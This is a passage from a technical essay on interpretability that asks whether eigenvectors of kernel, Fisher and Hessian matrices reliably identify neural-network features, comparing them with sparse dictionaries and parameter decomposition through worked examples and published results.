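Layerwise kernels avoid part of this problem, since rescaling a whole layer multiplies its kernel by a constant and does not change the eigenvectors. Rescaling individual neurons by different amounts still changes them.

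### Why the Fisher information does not fix the ranking

As a metric, the Fisher information does not depend on the choice of parameters. A metric assigns a length to each small step, and the squared length under the Fisher metric measures how much the step changes the model's output distribution. In the three-point model, raising θ₂ by 0.3 has squared length 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. In the new coordinates, the same step raises φ by 0.1 and has squared length 18 × 0.1² = 0.18.

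The leading eigenvector is the direction that changes the outputs most among all steps of length 1, where length means the ordinary length of the list of parameter changes. Unlike the change in outputs, this length depends on the coordinates. For example, a step of length 1 in φ can change θ₂ by 3.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows how to keep the eigenvalues at a minimum of the loss the same when the coordinates change. The method represents the way length is measured as a matrix R, converts both R and the Hessian H to the new coordinates, and uses the eigenvalues of R⁻¹H. Ordinary length in the original coordinates becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 9 in the new ones. Dividing 6 and 18 by these entries gives the original eigenvalues, 6 and 2.

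This keeps the answer consistent once someone has chosen how to measure length, but it gives no reason to prefer ordinary length in θ over ordinary length in φ. Kristiadi and colleagues leave rescalings like those of Dinh and colleagues to future work, because these rescalings move the network to a different point instead of giving the same point new coordinates.

The Fisher information F can serve as the ruler without any preferred coordinates, but measuring F against itself gives every direction the same value. The kernel becomes JF⁻¹Jᵀ. For squared error, F equals JᵀJ, so every nonzero eigenvalue of this kernel is 1. In the three-point model, the eigenvalues 6, 2 and 0 become 1, 1 and 0. The new kernel separates patterns that the model can produce from those it can't, but every combination of the two coordinates qualifies equally as a feature.

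Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information. Karakida and Osawa (2020) showed in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* that, in very wide networks, this makes all parts of the training error shrink at the same rate, so the network learns no pattern before any other. Yet exact natural gradient descent ends at the same parameters as ordinary gradient descent from the same starting point. In this setting, the eigenvalue order therefore describes the order in which ordinary gradient descent learns patterns, and one can't recover it from the function the trained network computes.

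Large networks also have directions with a Fisher eigenvalue of zero, so F has no inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues note that practitioners usually add a small constant ρ to the diagonal of F. A nonzero eigenvalue λ then becomes λ/(λ + ρ) instead of 1, so the directions can be ranked again. With ρ = 1, the two values are 0.86 and 0.67 in the original coordinates but 0.86 and 0.95 in the rescaled ones, so the order again depends on the choice of coordinates.

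### The choice of data

Both matrices sum contributions from the data points, so changing how often each input appears can change the features. If input A appears three times in the three-point data instead of once, the Gauss-Newton matrix has diagonal entries 8 and 4 and off-diagonal entries of 2. Its leading eigenvector turns by 22.5 degrees and the leading feature becomes s + 0.41t, even though the model can still fit the same correct answers with the same weights.

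*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* considers data on a circle, with constant density within each of several regions. The eigenfunctions are still waves within each region, but their frequency is proportional to the square root of the local density. A single eigenfunction therefore oscillates twice as fast where the data are four times as dense.

*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* corrects for uneven sampling by weighting each point according to the share of the space it represents. In the example above, points in the dense region would each get a quarter of the weight. This works when there is a natural reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a circle. For text, nobody knows what an even spread of inputs would be.

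The obvious reference for a language model is its training data, but researchers often choose a smaller dataset. Lin built the Gemma dataset from 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech. Rare parts of speech therefore have more weight than in ordinary stories, which could make grammatical differences more prominent among the leading eigenvectors. She drew new passages for her three repeats but kept the same balance, so she didn't test whether the result depends on it.

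### How stable the eigenvectors are in practice

Stability across random seeds is easiest to find before training. *Spectral Analysis of Hard-Constraint PINNs* (2025) compared the initial kernels of networks for solving differential equations. At a width of 500, the kernel's structure was very similar across seeds, though the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue varied more. Theory predicts this similarity for wide networks, but the kernels of trained networks may still differ.

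*Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared the leading eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian across image classifiers trained from different random seeds. The spaces these eigenvectors spanned overlapped much more than chance would predict, and the overlap was greatest when the number of eigenvectors equalled the layer's number of outputs.

However, Wu and colleagues' own explanation suggests that the overlap has little to do with shared features. Each of a layer's leading eigenvectors roughly combines a direction in the layer's output space with the layer's average input. When there are as many eigenvectors as outputs, the output directions span the whole output space, so the two networks' subspaces can differ only through their average inputs. ReLU activations are never negative, which makes any two averages point in broadly similar directions. Even two long lists of unrelated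 random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The predicted overlap is the square of the cosine similarity, about 0.56 in this example, whereas random subspaces in a layer with 400 inputs would overlap by 1/400. This prediction holds even if the individual output directions are completely different in the two networks. The overlap was weaker in networks with batch normalisation, which removes the average.

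Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the space spanned by the leading Hessian eigenvectors is more stable during training than the individual eigenvectors. When they varied the number of directions in this space for ten-class problems, the overlap between the spaces at earlier and later training steps stayed roughly constant for up to nine directions and fell steadily from ten onwards. Ten classes have nine independent differences between them, so the stable part of the space probably reflects the list of classes.

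The kernel's leading eigenvectors can also depend on the learning rate. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) trained networks from the same starting weights to roughly the same loss, using different learning rates. With larger learning rates, the correct labels aligned more closely with the leading eigenvectors. This happened in both a fully connected network and a small vision transformer, each trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 images.

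Lin's repeats with Gemma show that the scores were stable, but they don't show that the eigenvectors were stable. The best direction for nouns always scored above 0.95, but it came from layer 15 in the main experiment and from layers 16, 16 and 12 in the repeats. Several layers may contain nearly the same direction, or each sample may have produced a different direction that happens to separate nouns. Comparing the directions' values on a shared set of passages would show which is the case.

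### Replies to the objection

Investigators can deal with ties by reporting subspaces instead of individual eigenvectors, as Lin does for modular addition, but they still have to decide where each subspace ends. In one of Lin's transformer runs with two key frequencies, the first group of eigenvectors for the MLP's output matrix scored 2.92 out of 4 for the waves of the inputs and 1.00 for the waves of a + b. The next group scored 0.98 and 2.70. Together, the two groups contain nearly all of both families of waves, with scores of 3.90 and 3.70, but the kernel's ordering put about one direction from each family in the other family's group. Subspaces also still depend on the choice of coordinates, since rescaling a parameter can move a direction from one group to another.

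Another reply is that the training parameterisation isn't arbitrary, because the optimiser uses it. Writing θ₂ as 3φ changes how the three-point model learns. At ηt = 0.1, 17% of the error along the second coordinate remains instead of 82%, so the new eigenvalues correctly predict the new order in which the coordinates are learned. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) similarly argues that rescaling changes gradients as well as Hessians, so Dinh and colleagues' objection would also count against gradient-based training, which works well. Weight decay also penalises some rescalings more than others. In f(x) = abx₁ + cdx₂, it penalises c = 10 and d = 0.1 more than c = d = 1, because the squares add up to about 100 instead of 2.

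This is a good argument for using eigenvectors to describe training, but a weaker one for using them to describe what the trained network computes, because natural gradient descent can reach the same function without learning them in any particular order. The argument also implies that the kernel should match the optimiser. Lin trained her modular-addition networks with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, but the kernel she analysed weights all parameters equally, as plain gradient descent would.

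The remaining option is to build invariance into the definition, as Bushnaq and colleagues propose. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a simple example, which multiplies the Hessian on both sides by the weights. If θ₂ = 1 in the three-point model, its contribution is 1² × 2 = 2. In the new coordinates, φ = 1/3 and the contribution is (1/3)² × 18, which is also 2. The result is unaffected by rescaling but not by changes that mix parameters, and it is a measure of flatness, not a list of features. The interaction basis handles linear mixing of a layer's activations by using their variance to set the scale, which makes its ranking depend on the data instead.

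An experiment could help decide between these replies. In Gemma, one could multiply the activations entering an MLP's output matrix by random factors and divide the matching weights by the same factors. The model would compute the same function, but the layer's kernel would change. If the kernel's eigenvectors then separated grammatical categories less well, the scale learned in training would contain useful information, as defenders of the training parameterisation expect. If an invariant method did better than both the original and rescaled kernels, that would favour building invariance in. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) tried something similar on a two-layer ReLU network. Rescaling changed the Hessian's spectrum, but the top eigenvectors remained connected to the boundary between classes, which suggests that some of what they capture survives rescaling.

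To test whether individual eigenvectors are meaningful, one could compute them on two random halves of a dataset and compare their values on a third set of inputs. If the eigenvectors differed but the subspaces they span matched, only the subspaces would be worth interpreting. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) uses a similar measure during training. It tracks how far the leading kernel eigenvectors rotate after the parameters change, and excludes those with small eigenvalues because they are noisy. Networks trained from different seeds are harder to compare because they may have learned different features. For example, two transformers that use different frequencies for modular addition should have different eigenvectors, so a fair test needs networks already known to use the same internal computations.

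## Whether a network has more features than eigenvectors can separate

The eigenvectors of these matrices are orthogonal, and a d-dimensional space has at most d orthogonal directions. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, even a perfectly stable set of eigenvectors would therefore miss some features. This is a strong objection to methods that choose axes for a layer's activations, but a weaker one to the kernel, because its eigenvectors belong to a much larger space.

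### The limit set by a layer's width

PCA and the interaction basis return at most one axis per dimension. Elhage and colleagues describe a network that stores five features in two dimensions, as directions arranged in a pentagon. No two of these directions are at right angles, so at most one feature can coincide with an axis. If the features are also equally common and equally strong, the activations vary equally in all directions and PCA returns an arbitrary pair of axes. The developers of the interaction basis favoured a limit of this kind as the explanation for its failure on GPT-2.

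Letting each end of an axis represent a different feature can double the limit. Elhage and colleagues' network stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors, so two perpendicular axes are enough to separate them, with one feature at each end. Orthogonal axes cannot give each feature its own end when there are more than two features per dimension.

A kernel eigenvector is a list of values over the data, so the number of eigenvectors depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the network. In Lin's Gemma experiment, the kernel has 655,360 rows (1,024 passages times 640 gradient components) and could have that many eigenvectors, although the model's layers are only 640 wide.

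However, the layerwise kernel for one output of a transformer's final matrix depends only on the activations, so it has no more useful eigenvectors than the layer has dimensions. If the gradients also vary between inputs, the limit rises to the number of activation dimensions times the number of gradient dimensions. A layerwise kernel can therefore separate features in superposition only when later parts of the network process the inputs differently.

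### Features that are rarely active together

Features aren't necessarily orthogonal, even in a space large enough for them to be. Suppose features are independent, and each is on (1) for a fraction p of the inputs and off (0) for the rest. Over N inputs, the list of values for one feature has squared length pN, and two features are both on for p²N inputs. The cosine of the angle between their lists is therefore p²N/pN = p. For features that are on for 1% of inputs, the angle is 89.4 degrees.

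Sparse features can be crowded together in a layer and still be almost orthogonal over the data, because their overlap across the inputs doesn't depend on how the network arranges them inside the layer. In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows have a cosine of 0.31 and non-neighbouring arrows have a cosine of −0.81. Across the inputs, the cosine between any two on-off features that are each active 10% of the time is only 0.1.

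Small overlaps between many features can add up to a large eigenvalue. Suppose a kernel gives equal weight to 1,000 such features, each on for 1% of inputs. If a single feature alone would have an eigenvalue of 1, the leading eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, and it measures how many features are on. The other 999 eigenvalues are all 0.99. Subtracting each feature's average removes the overlap and the large eigenvalue, but then all 1,000 eigenvalues are equal, so every mixture of features is also an eigenvector.

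Sparsity makes two features much easier for eigenvectors to separate, provided the kernel gives them different weights. If one feature has 10% more weight than the other, the leading eigenvector is 29 degrees from the stronger feature when p is 0.1, but only 6 degrees when p is 0.01. If one has twice the weight of the other, the angles are 5.5 degrees and 0.6 degrees. A language model with many thousands of features presumably has many with nearly equal weights, and the eigenvectors would still mix those.

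The data contain the information needed to separate them, but eigenvectors don't reflect it. If two independent features are each on for 10% of inputs, their sum is nonzero on 19% of inputs and their difference on 18%, so an investigator who looks for the sparsest directions would choose the original features. Fourth powers also distinguish the features from their mixtures. When every pattern is scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the average fourth power is 8.1 for each feature and 5.6 for the sum or difference. Eigenvectors depend only on averages of products of two values, which are the same for every rotation of the pair. One could use the kernel to find a group of features and then rotate the group to make it sparse, much as Lin used a smoothness rule to separate waves.

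Any orthogonal method has more difficulty with features that aren't independent. If "dog" applies to 1% of inputs and "animal" to 5%, including every dog, the cosine between them is 0.45, so they can't both be eigenvectors. A spectral method has to describe such concepts through contrasts, such as animals versus plants and canaries versus salmon in the earlier example. A dictionary of overlapping directions can contain both "dog" and "animal".

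### Lin's experiment with superposition

In earlier versions of his paper, Lin tested the kernel on the toy network that Elhage and colleagues had used to demonstrate superposition. The network compresses a list of features into a smaller hidden layer and then tries to reconstruct the list. The true features are the entries of the list, so Lin could check the eigenvectors against them. Lin reported sharp drops in the eigenvalues and found that the leading eigenvectors matched the true features in both the sparse case, with a lot of superposition, and the dense case, with little or none. The latest version omits this experiment and covers only modular addition and Gemma.

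The kernel can find five features in a two-dimensional layer. Suppose the network's output for feature i is ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ), where h is the hidden layer, wᵢ is the feature's arrow and bᵢ is a constant. The five arrows have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each input contains one feature with value 1, and every constant is −0.31. If the input contains feature i, h equals wᵢ and the output is 0.69. If it contains another feature, wᵢ · h is less than 0.31, so the output and its gradient are both zero.

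The kernel for output i is therefore zero unless both inputs contain feature i. When they do, the gradient with respect to wᵢ is 2wᵢ, which contributes 4 to the kernel entry, and the gradient with respect to the constant contributes 1. The kernel's only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the on-off pattern of feature i. Five outputs give five such kernels, so the method finds all five features.

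Stacking the outputs into a single kernel gives each feature an eigenvalue of 5 times the number of inputs that contain it. Equally common features then have equal eigenvalues, so they mix again in the eigenvectors, unless the kernel weights the outputs by importance, as the training loss does in these networks.

This supports the claim that superposition in a layer doesn't by itself prevent the kernel's eigenvectors from separating features. But the test is easier than the one that matters for interpretability, because every feature has its own input and output, and the ReLU at the output separates the features. In a language model, a feature such as "this is a French sentence" has no output unit of its own. It affects thousands of token scores, which many other features also affect.

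### Sparse directions in the gradients

The main alternative to the spectral view is that features are sparse and overcomplete, meaning that there are more features than dimensions and only a few are active on any input. This view is compatible with using gradients. Suppose a network has three types of input, whose gradients point 120 degrees apart in a plane of parameter space. The Gauss-Newton matrix has two equal eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are an arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions in that plane. A method that can use three directions, but only one per input, would recover the three gradient directions.

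Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, turned this idea into a method. They note that Matena and Raffel had earlier looked for principal directions in the Fisher information of individual samples, which is close to the spectral approach. Their own method works in three steps:

1. Pair each input with a second input chosen at random, and measure how far apart the network's two outputs are.
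2. Calculate the gradient of this distance with respect to the parameters, treating the second output as fixed.
3. Learn a set of parameter directions from which a small number can approximately rebuild each gradient.

The learned directions, called subnetworks, don't have to be orthogonal. The researchers can move the network's parameters along each one to see which predictions change.

On the pentagon network, the method found five subnetworks, one per feature, with arrows almost parallel to the true ones. Moving along a subnetwork mostly changed the output for its own feature. The subnetworks left 19% of the gradients unexplained. Chrisman and colleagues attribute this to interference between features, but their settings may also have contributed, because they kept 10% of the coefficients in every experiment. With five directions, that averaged half a direction per input.

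A harder test used a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs, trained to compute random linear combinations of its inputs. Its features share weights as well as hidden dimensions. The method found one subnetwork per input and left 6.4% unexplained. The coefficients recovered from the subnetworks correlated with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

The results on real networks are more suggestive than conclusive. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention layer of a small model trained on TinyStories into 100 subnetworks, which left 40% of the gradients unexplained. Many of the subnetworks seemed to have a recognisable role. One had its strongest effect after the word "Thank", where the model predicts "you". Another affected the predictions of "head" after "shook his" and "other" after "looked at each". This could be a single feature for stock phrases or two features that the method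 failed to separate. In a small image network, the unexplained share was lower, at 23%, but the subnetworks were harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues didn't compare the subnetworks with eigenvectors in either network, so the experiments don't show how much sparsity improved the result.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition, a related group of methods, looks for parts that add up to the network's original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* contrasts this with Chrisman and colleagues' method, which reconstructs each sample's gradient.

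*Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out that the singular value decomposition returns at most as many parts as the matrix's rank. The pentagon network's matrix has 2 rows and 5 columns, so its rank is at most 2, and the decomposition can't separate the five features. The paper introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains a larger number of parts that add up to the original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, runs the network with only the most important parts, and trains them to reproduce the original output, with a penalty that keeps each part simple.

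In the pentagon network, the parts pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of the matrix, with an average cosine of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. The method also found a separate part for each of the 100 functions that a layer of 50 neurons computes. It needed careful tuning, because the results got worse when the researchers allowed too many or too few active parts.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues no longer estimate importance from gradients, because such estimates are often inaccurate. Instead, they use a small network to predict how important each part is to the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then multiply each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and require the output to stay the same. A part with importance 0 can therefore be anywhere from fully off to fully on. Training still uses gradients, but importance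 is now defined by how removing a part affects the output.

The new method recovered the pentagon's columns with an average cosine of 1.000 and almost the right length. It also corrected an earlier result for the layer with 50 neurons and 100 functions. The older method had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, but the new one found that the matrix acts as a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues blame the earlier result on a poor choice for the number of active parts. A sparse method can therefore find a plausible feature for every function even when the network doesn't have separate mechanisms for them.

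The April 2026 version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, not just random ones. The paper applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method was allowed 38,912 parts across 24 matrices and ended up using 9,972. About 205 of these are active on a typical token.

These numbers complicate the case for overcomplete features. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so the singular value decomposition would produce at most 18,432 parts in total. The method could have used about twice that number, but it used about half of it. Some matrices may still have more parts than their rank, and the parts don't need to be orthogonal. But in this model, being able to choose sparse, overlapping directions seems to matter more than being able to have a very large number of them.

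When all the parts in use are on, they reproduce the model well, with a loss of 2.72 compared with the original's 2.71. With only the parts that the method considers important, the loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The researchers also searched for the worst combination of supposedly unimportant parts. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such searches wouldn't be desirable, but the result makes it hard to say that the unimportant parts are unused.

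In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) try to extend the approach to larger models. They argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses. Their method learns a decomposition of one weight matrix while training a sparse autoencoder on the activations. It pairs each activation feature with one part of the matrix, and that part is on exactly when the feature is.

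They tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To measure how interpretable the parts are, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active. In Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 62%. The April method scored 20%, which is chance, and its parts also tended to be active on the same tokens. On a similar test with its own four-layer model, the April method had done about as well as transcoders, which are sparse models trained to imitate a network's MLP layers, so its poor score on Gemma probably has more to do with scaling than with the idea itself.

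The comparison raises a problem for all views that define features by their effect on the network's output. The method that did better on Gemma trains each part to reproduce what its own matrix produces, without using the network's output. When Cao, Pruinelli and Thai added the April method's tests for removing parts, the results were mixed or worse, so they left the tests out. The difficulty of training through many layers may explain some of this. But the results suggest that much of what makes features interpretable is sparsity, and that knowledge of later layers is less essential than supporters of gradients expect.

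### Sparse methods have their own uniqueness problem

Dropping orthogonality allows more features but makes them harder to determine uniquely. An eigendecomposition of a given matrix always gives the same answer, except when eigenvalues tie, but a sparse dictionary is trained from random starting values and can learn different features each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that about 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

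The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones miss, along with finer versions of features that smaller ones have. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions from the first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a feature splits whenever someone trains a larger or a second dictionary, the original dictionary doesn't show what the network's basic features are.

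Parameter decomposition seems to solve the problem of the number of features growing with the size of the dictionary. A method that only has to reconstruct the output could split one mechanism into many specialised copies and turn on one at a time. Parameter decomposition prevents this because the output has to stay the same even if some of the other copies are on, and together the copies would have far too large an effect. As predicted, the number of parts in use in the four-layer model stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold. In transcoders, the number of features grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

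It doesn't solve the problem of random seeds. The researchers matched each direction from one run with the most similar direction from another and averaged the cosines:

| Method | Average cosine between seeds |
|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition, directions read | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, directions written | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on its own layer | 0.81 |
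| Parameter decomposition before training | 0.13 |

The last two transcoders differ only in their training target, and the one trained to reproduce the final output is much less consistent. Many internal changes can produce the same output, so the output alone constrains the features weakly. The researchers are unsure how much weight to give these scores because they doubt that a single correct decomposition exists.

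Sparse methods also need much more data. Lin's Gemma experiment used about 65,000 tokens, which she thinks is too few to train a sparse autoencoder, so she compared the kernel only with PCA. She considers the kernel's ability to work with small datasets one of its advantages. An investigator with only a few hundred examples of a rare behaviour might reasonably start with eigenvectors, even if a sparse dictionary would be better with unlimited data.

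### Whether the axes need rotating

Both sides of this dispute assume that we have to look for directions other than the network's own neurons. The neuron studies from late 2026 give reason to doubt this. If Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap are right that neurons seldom mix unrelated concepts, then rotating the axes of an MLP layer would mostly replace clean neurons with mixtures of unrelated concepts. PCA mixes neurons in this way whenever several of them vary by similar amounts, because nothing then favours the original axes.

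A network could have clean neurons and still have superposition. A transformer's MLP layers usually have several times as many neurons as there are dimensions in the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers. The 67-million-parameter model has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and 768 residual stream dimensions. Each neuron writes to the residual stream in its own direction, so 3,072 clean neurons would give four directions per dimension in every layer, and they couldn't all be orthogonal. The neurons would then form an overcomplete dictionary that is already part of the network, so finding it wouldn't require choosing a random seed.

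Cammarata's distinction between positive and negative activations also applies to the other methods. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that some parts had two unrelated roles, depending on whether the activations pointed strongly along a direction or against it. An eigenvector could also have two unrelated roles, as with the pairs of opposite arrows. Lin scores each direction by how well it ranks passages from one end to the other, so a direction with clear but unrelated meanings at its two ends would score low.

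The case for the network's own units is weaker in attention layers. In the second layer of the four-layer model, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token, and earlier work would have treated that head as the unit responsible for this behavior. The decomposition instead produced a pair of parts, one for queries and one for keys, each spread over several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution sharply reduced it in every head that had attended to them. Studying one head at a time would have turned up several incomplete versions of the same mechanism.

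The kernel doesn't depend on this choice in the same way, because it doesn't assign axes to the activations. If a neuron is clean, sparse and important to the output, its values over the data could be close to an eigenvector, but nobody seems to have compared neurons with eigenvectors this way. In Gemma, one could take the neurons whose activations best predict each grammatical label and check whether the kernel's leading directions match them individually or only as a group. Individual matches would mean that the eigenvectors recover units the network already has, whereas a match only as a group would mean that they find the right space but mix the features within it.

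## Whether a strong effect on the output marks a human concept

A network's leading eigenvectors might not match concepts that people recognise, even if its eigenvectors were stable and numerous enough to separate its features. An eigenvalue measures a direction's effect on the outputs, averaged over the data, so the direction for a concept the network has learned can have a small eigenvalue if the concept is rare or changes the output only slightly.

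### Frequency times effect

Dividing the Gauss-Newton matrix by the number of inputs gives the average of each gradient times its own transpose. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs share one gradient direction of size g, and the other inputs have no gradient along it. That direction's eigenvalue is pg², so a rarer concept needs larger gradients to reach the same eigenvalue:

| Share of inputs with the concept | Gradient size needed for an eigenvalue of 1 |
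|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A property that every input has can rank high even if it only modestly affects the output for each one. This may be why position in the text dominated the interaction basis of GPT-2.

The Fisher information gives less weight to confident predictions, which puts some well-learned concepts at a further disadvantage. If a network goes from being undecided between two answers to giving one a probability of 0.99, and the gradients of the raw output stay the same, the eigenvalue falls by a factor of about 25.

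A rare concept may also be missing from the data. A sample of 1,024 passages, the size Lin used for Gemma, has about a 10% chance of including a concept that occurs in 1 passage in 10,000. An investigator can raise p by collecting passages that contain the concept, but only after deciding what to look for.

Eigenvalues further down the spectrum are usually closer together, so the eigenvectors there are more likely to be arbitrary mixtures. This is a problem for defenders of eigenvectors who would treat all of them as features, whatever their rank.

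### What the lower part of the spectrum holds

The best evidence about small eigenvalues comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They approximated the Fisher information of each weight matrix with the factorisation behind the interaction basis, which let them write the weights as a sum of components, each pairing an activation eigenvector with a gradient eigenvector. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, they kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest from two of the three MLP matrices.

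Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of a set of memorised passages, continuing each for 48 tokens. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of them exactly, and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
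| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on the factual questions fell most for the rarest relations. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but changed little for naming a country's largest city.

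These results fit the frequency argument. Suppose a million inputs share one mechanism with gradients of size 1, and the network has also memorised 10,000 of them, each along its own direction with a gradient of size 10. The shared direction has an eigenvalue of 1, and each memorised direction has one of 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. Together the memorised directions have as much curvature as the shared one, but each ranks far below it. Averaging over inputs dilutes the memorised directions. Merullo and colleagues write that such directions largely cancel in the average, but contributions to the Fisher information can't cancel because no input can contribute negative curvature.

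"Chief executive of a company" is a recognisable human concept, and the model's knowledge of it depended heavily on directions that a ranking by curvature would discard. But the experiment deleted many millions of components at once, so it doesn't show that any single low-curvature eigenvector corresponds to a concept. The effect also isn't unique to curvature. Deleting the smallest singular values of some weight matrices, which requires no gradients, reduced recitation about as much in this model (to 3.0% and 17.5%), though it worked less well on quotations in a smaller model.

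The damage to arithmetic is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised individual sums or has a precise general method that few inputs use. In the small addition model analysed with POLCA, carrying a digit appeared in the second direction, probably because about half of the digits required a carry. The same skill can rank high or low depending on what else is in the data.

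### Whether early learning tracks concepts

Another defence of the ranking is that networks learn large-eigenvalue directions first, and what they learn first might be the most basic concepts. Saxe and colleagues' networks learned broad categories before narrow ones. But the broad categories were also the strongest statistical patterns in their data, which may not be true of other data.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers first rely on the mean and covariance of their inputs and only later on more complex statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested this by editing images of one class to give them the mean and covariance of another. Early in training, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images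 to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks also classified artificial images that matched a class only in these statistics, although the artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like planes or birds to a person.

Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of nonsense text, one in which each token appears independently with its usual frequency and one in which each token depends only on the token before it. They then measured the Pythia language models' loss on this text at different points in training. Loss reached its initial low on the first kind before the second, in both cases within the first few hundred steps. It then rose until about step 1,000, as the models' predictions began to reflect more than these simple statistics. Loss later fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the statistics from the preceding text.

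These models therefore first learned how common each token is, which helps with almost every prediction but isn't the kind of concept an interpreter wants. Part of this early fit later disappeared, so a pattern learned first isn't necessarily prominent in the final network.

Frequency can affect when a network learns a skill even if every skill is equally well defined. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 500 puzzles. In each, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of 1s. The puzzles were equally distinct as skills, but some appeared much more often than others. The time to learn a puzzle was proportional to its frequency to the power −0.81, so one that was 100 times rarer took about 42 times as long. With a fixed kernel and gradients of equal size, it would take 100 times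 as long.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains one sparse dictionary on several checkpoints of a language model and estimates how much each feature affects the output at each checkpoint. This method could test more directly whether features that align with large kernel eigenvalues appear earlier in real language models, and whether people find those features easier to recognise.

### Grouping inputs by their gradients

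Gradients can be informative even if the ranking isn't. If a network processes two inputs in the same way, their gradients should point in similar directions, however rare such inputs are. Michaud and colleagues use this idea to look for skills in a language model:

1. **Choose tokens.** Take 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts confidently and correctly, leaving out many that it could copy from earlier in the text.
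2. **Normalise the gradients.** Calculate the gradient of the loss on each token and scale it to length 1.
3. **Compare directions.** Convert the angle between each pair of gradients into a similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 1/2 for directions at right angles.
4. **Cluster.** Divide the tokens into 400 groups with similar gradients.

Normalising removes the factor g² from the earlier formula but leaves p, so a skill doesn't need a strong effect to stand out, but frequent skills still get larger eigenvalues. If 9,900 tokens share one direction and 100 share another at right angles to it, the eigenvalues of the normalised kernel are 9,900 and 100. Clustering treats both as groups. The clustering algorithm uses eigenvectors of a rescaled similarity matrix, but only to form the groups. A skill that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would still supply only one example, too few for a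 cluster.

Many of the clusters were coherent. One contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, even though the numbers differed. Most clusters involved a single predicted token, but usually in similar contexts. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, one cluster contained commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

The method puts each token in exactly one cluster, although Michaud and colleagues think most predictions depend on several skills. They also describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable. Most clusters group predictions of the same token, so some may reflect the model's output more than how the model computed it.

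Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, developed a related method and applied it to 780,000 tokens. They slightly perturbed the parameters of Pythia-14M many times and recorded how the loss on each token covaried with a measurement of each attention head. Before clustering, they removed the leading principal component, which is common to all tokens. Ranking patterns by size would have put this component first.

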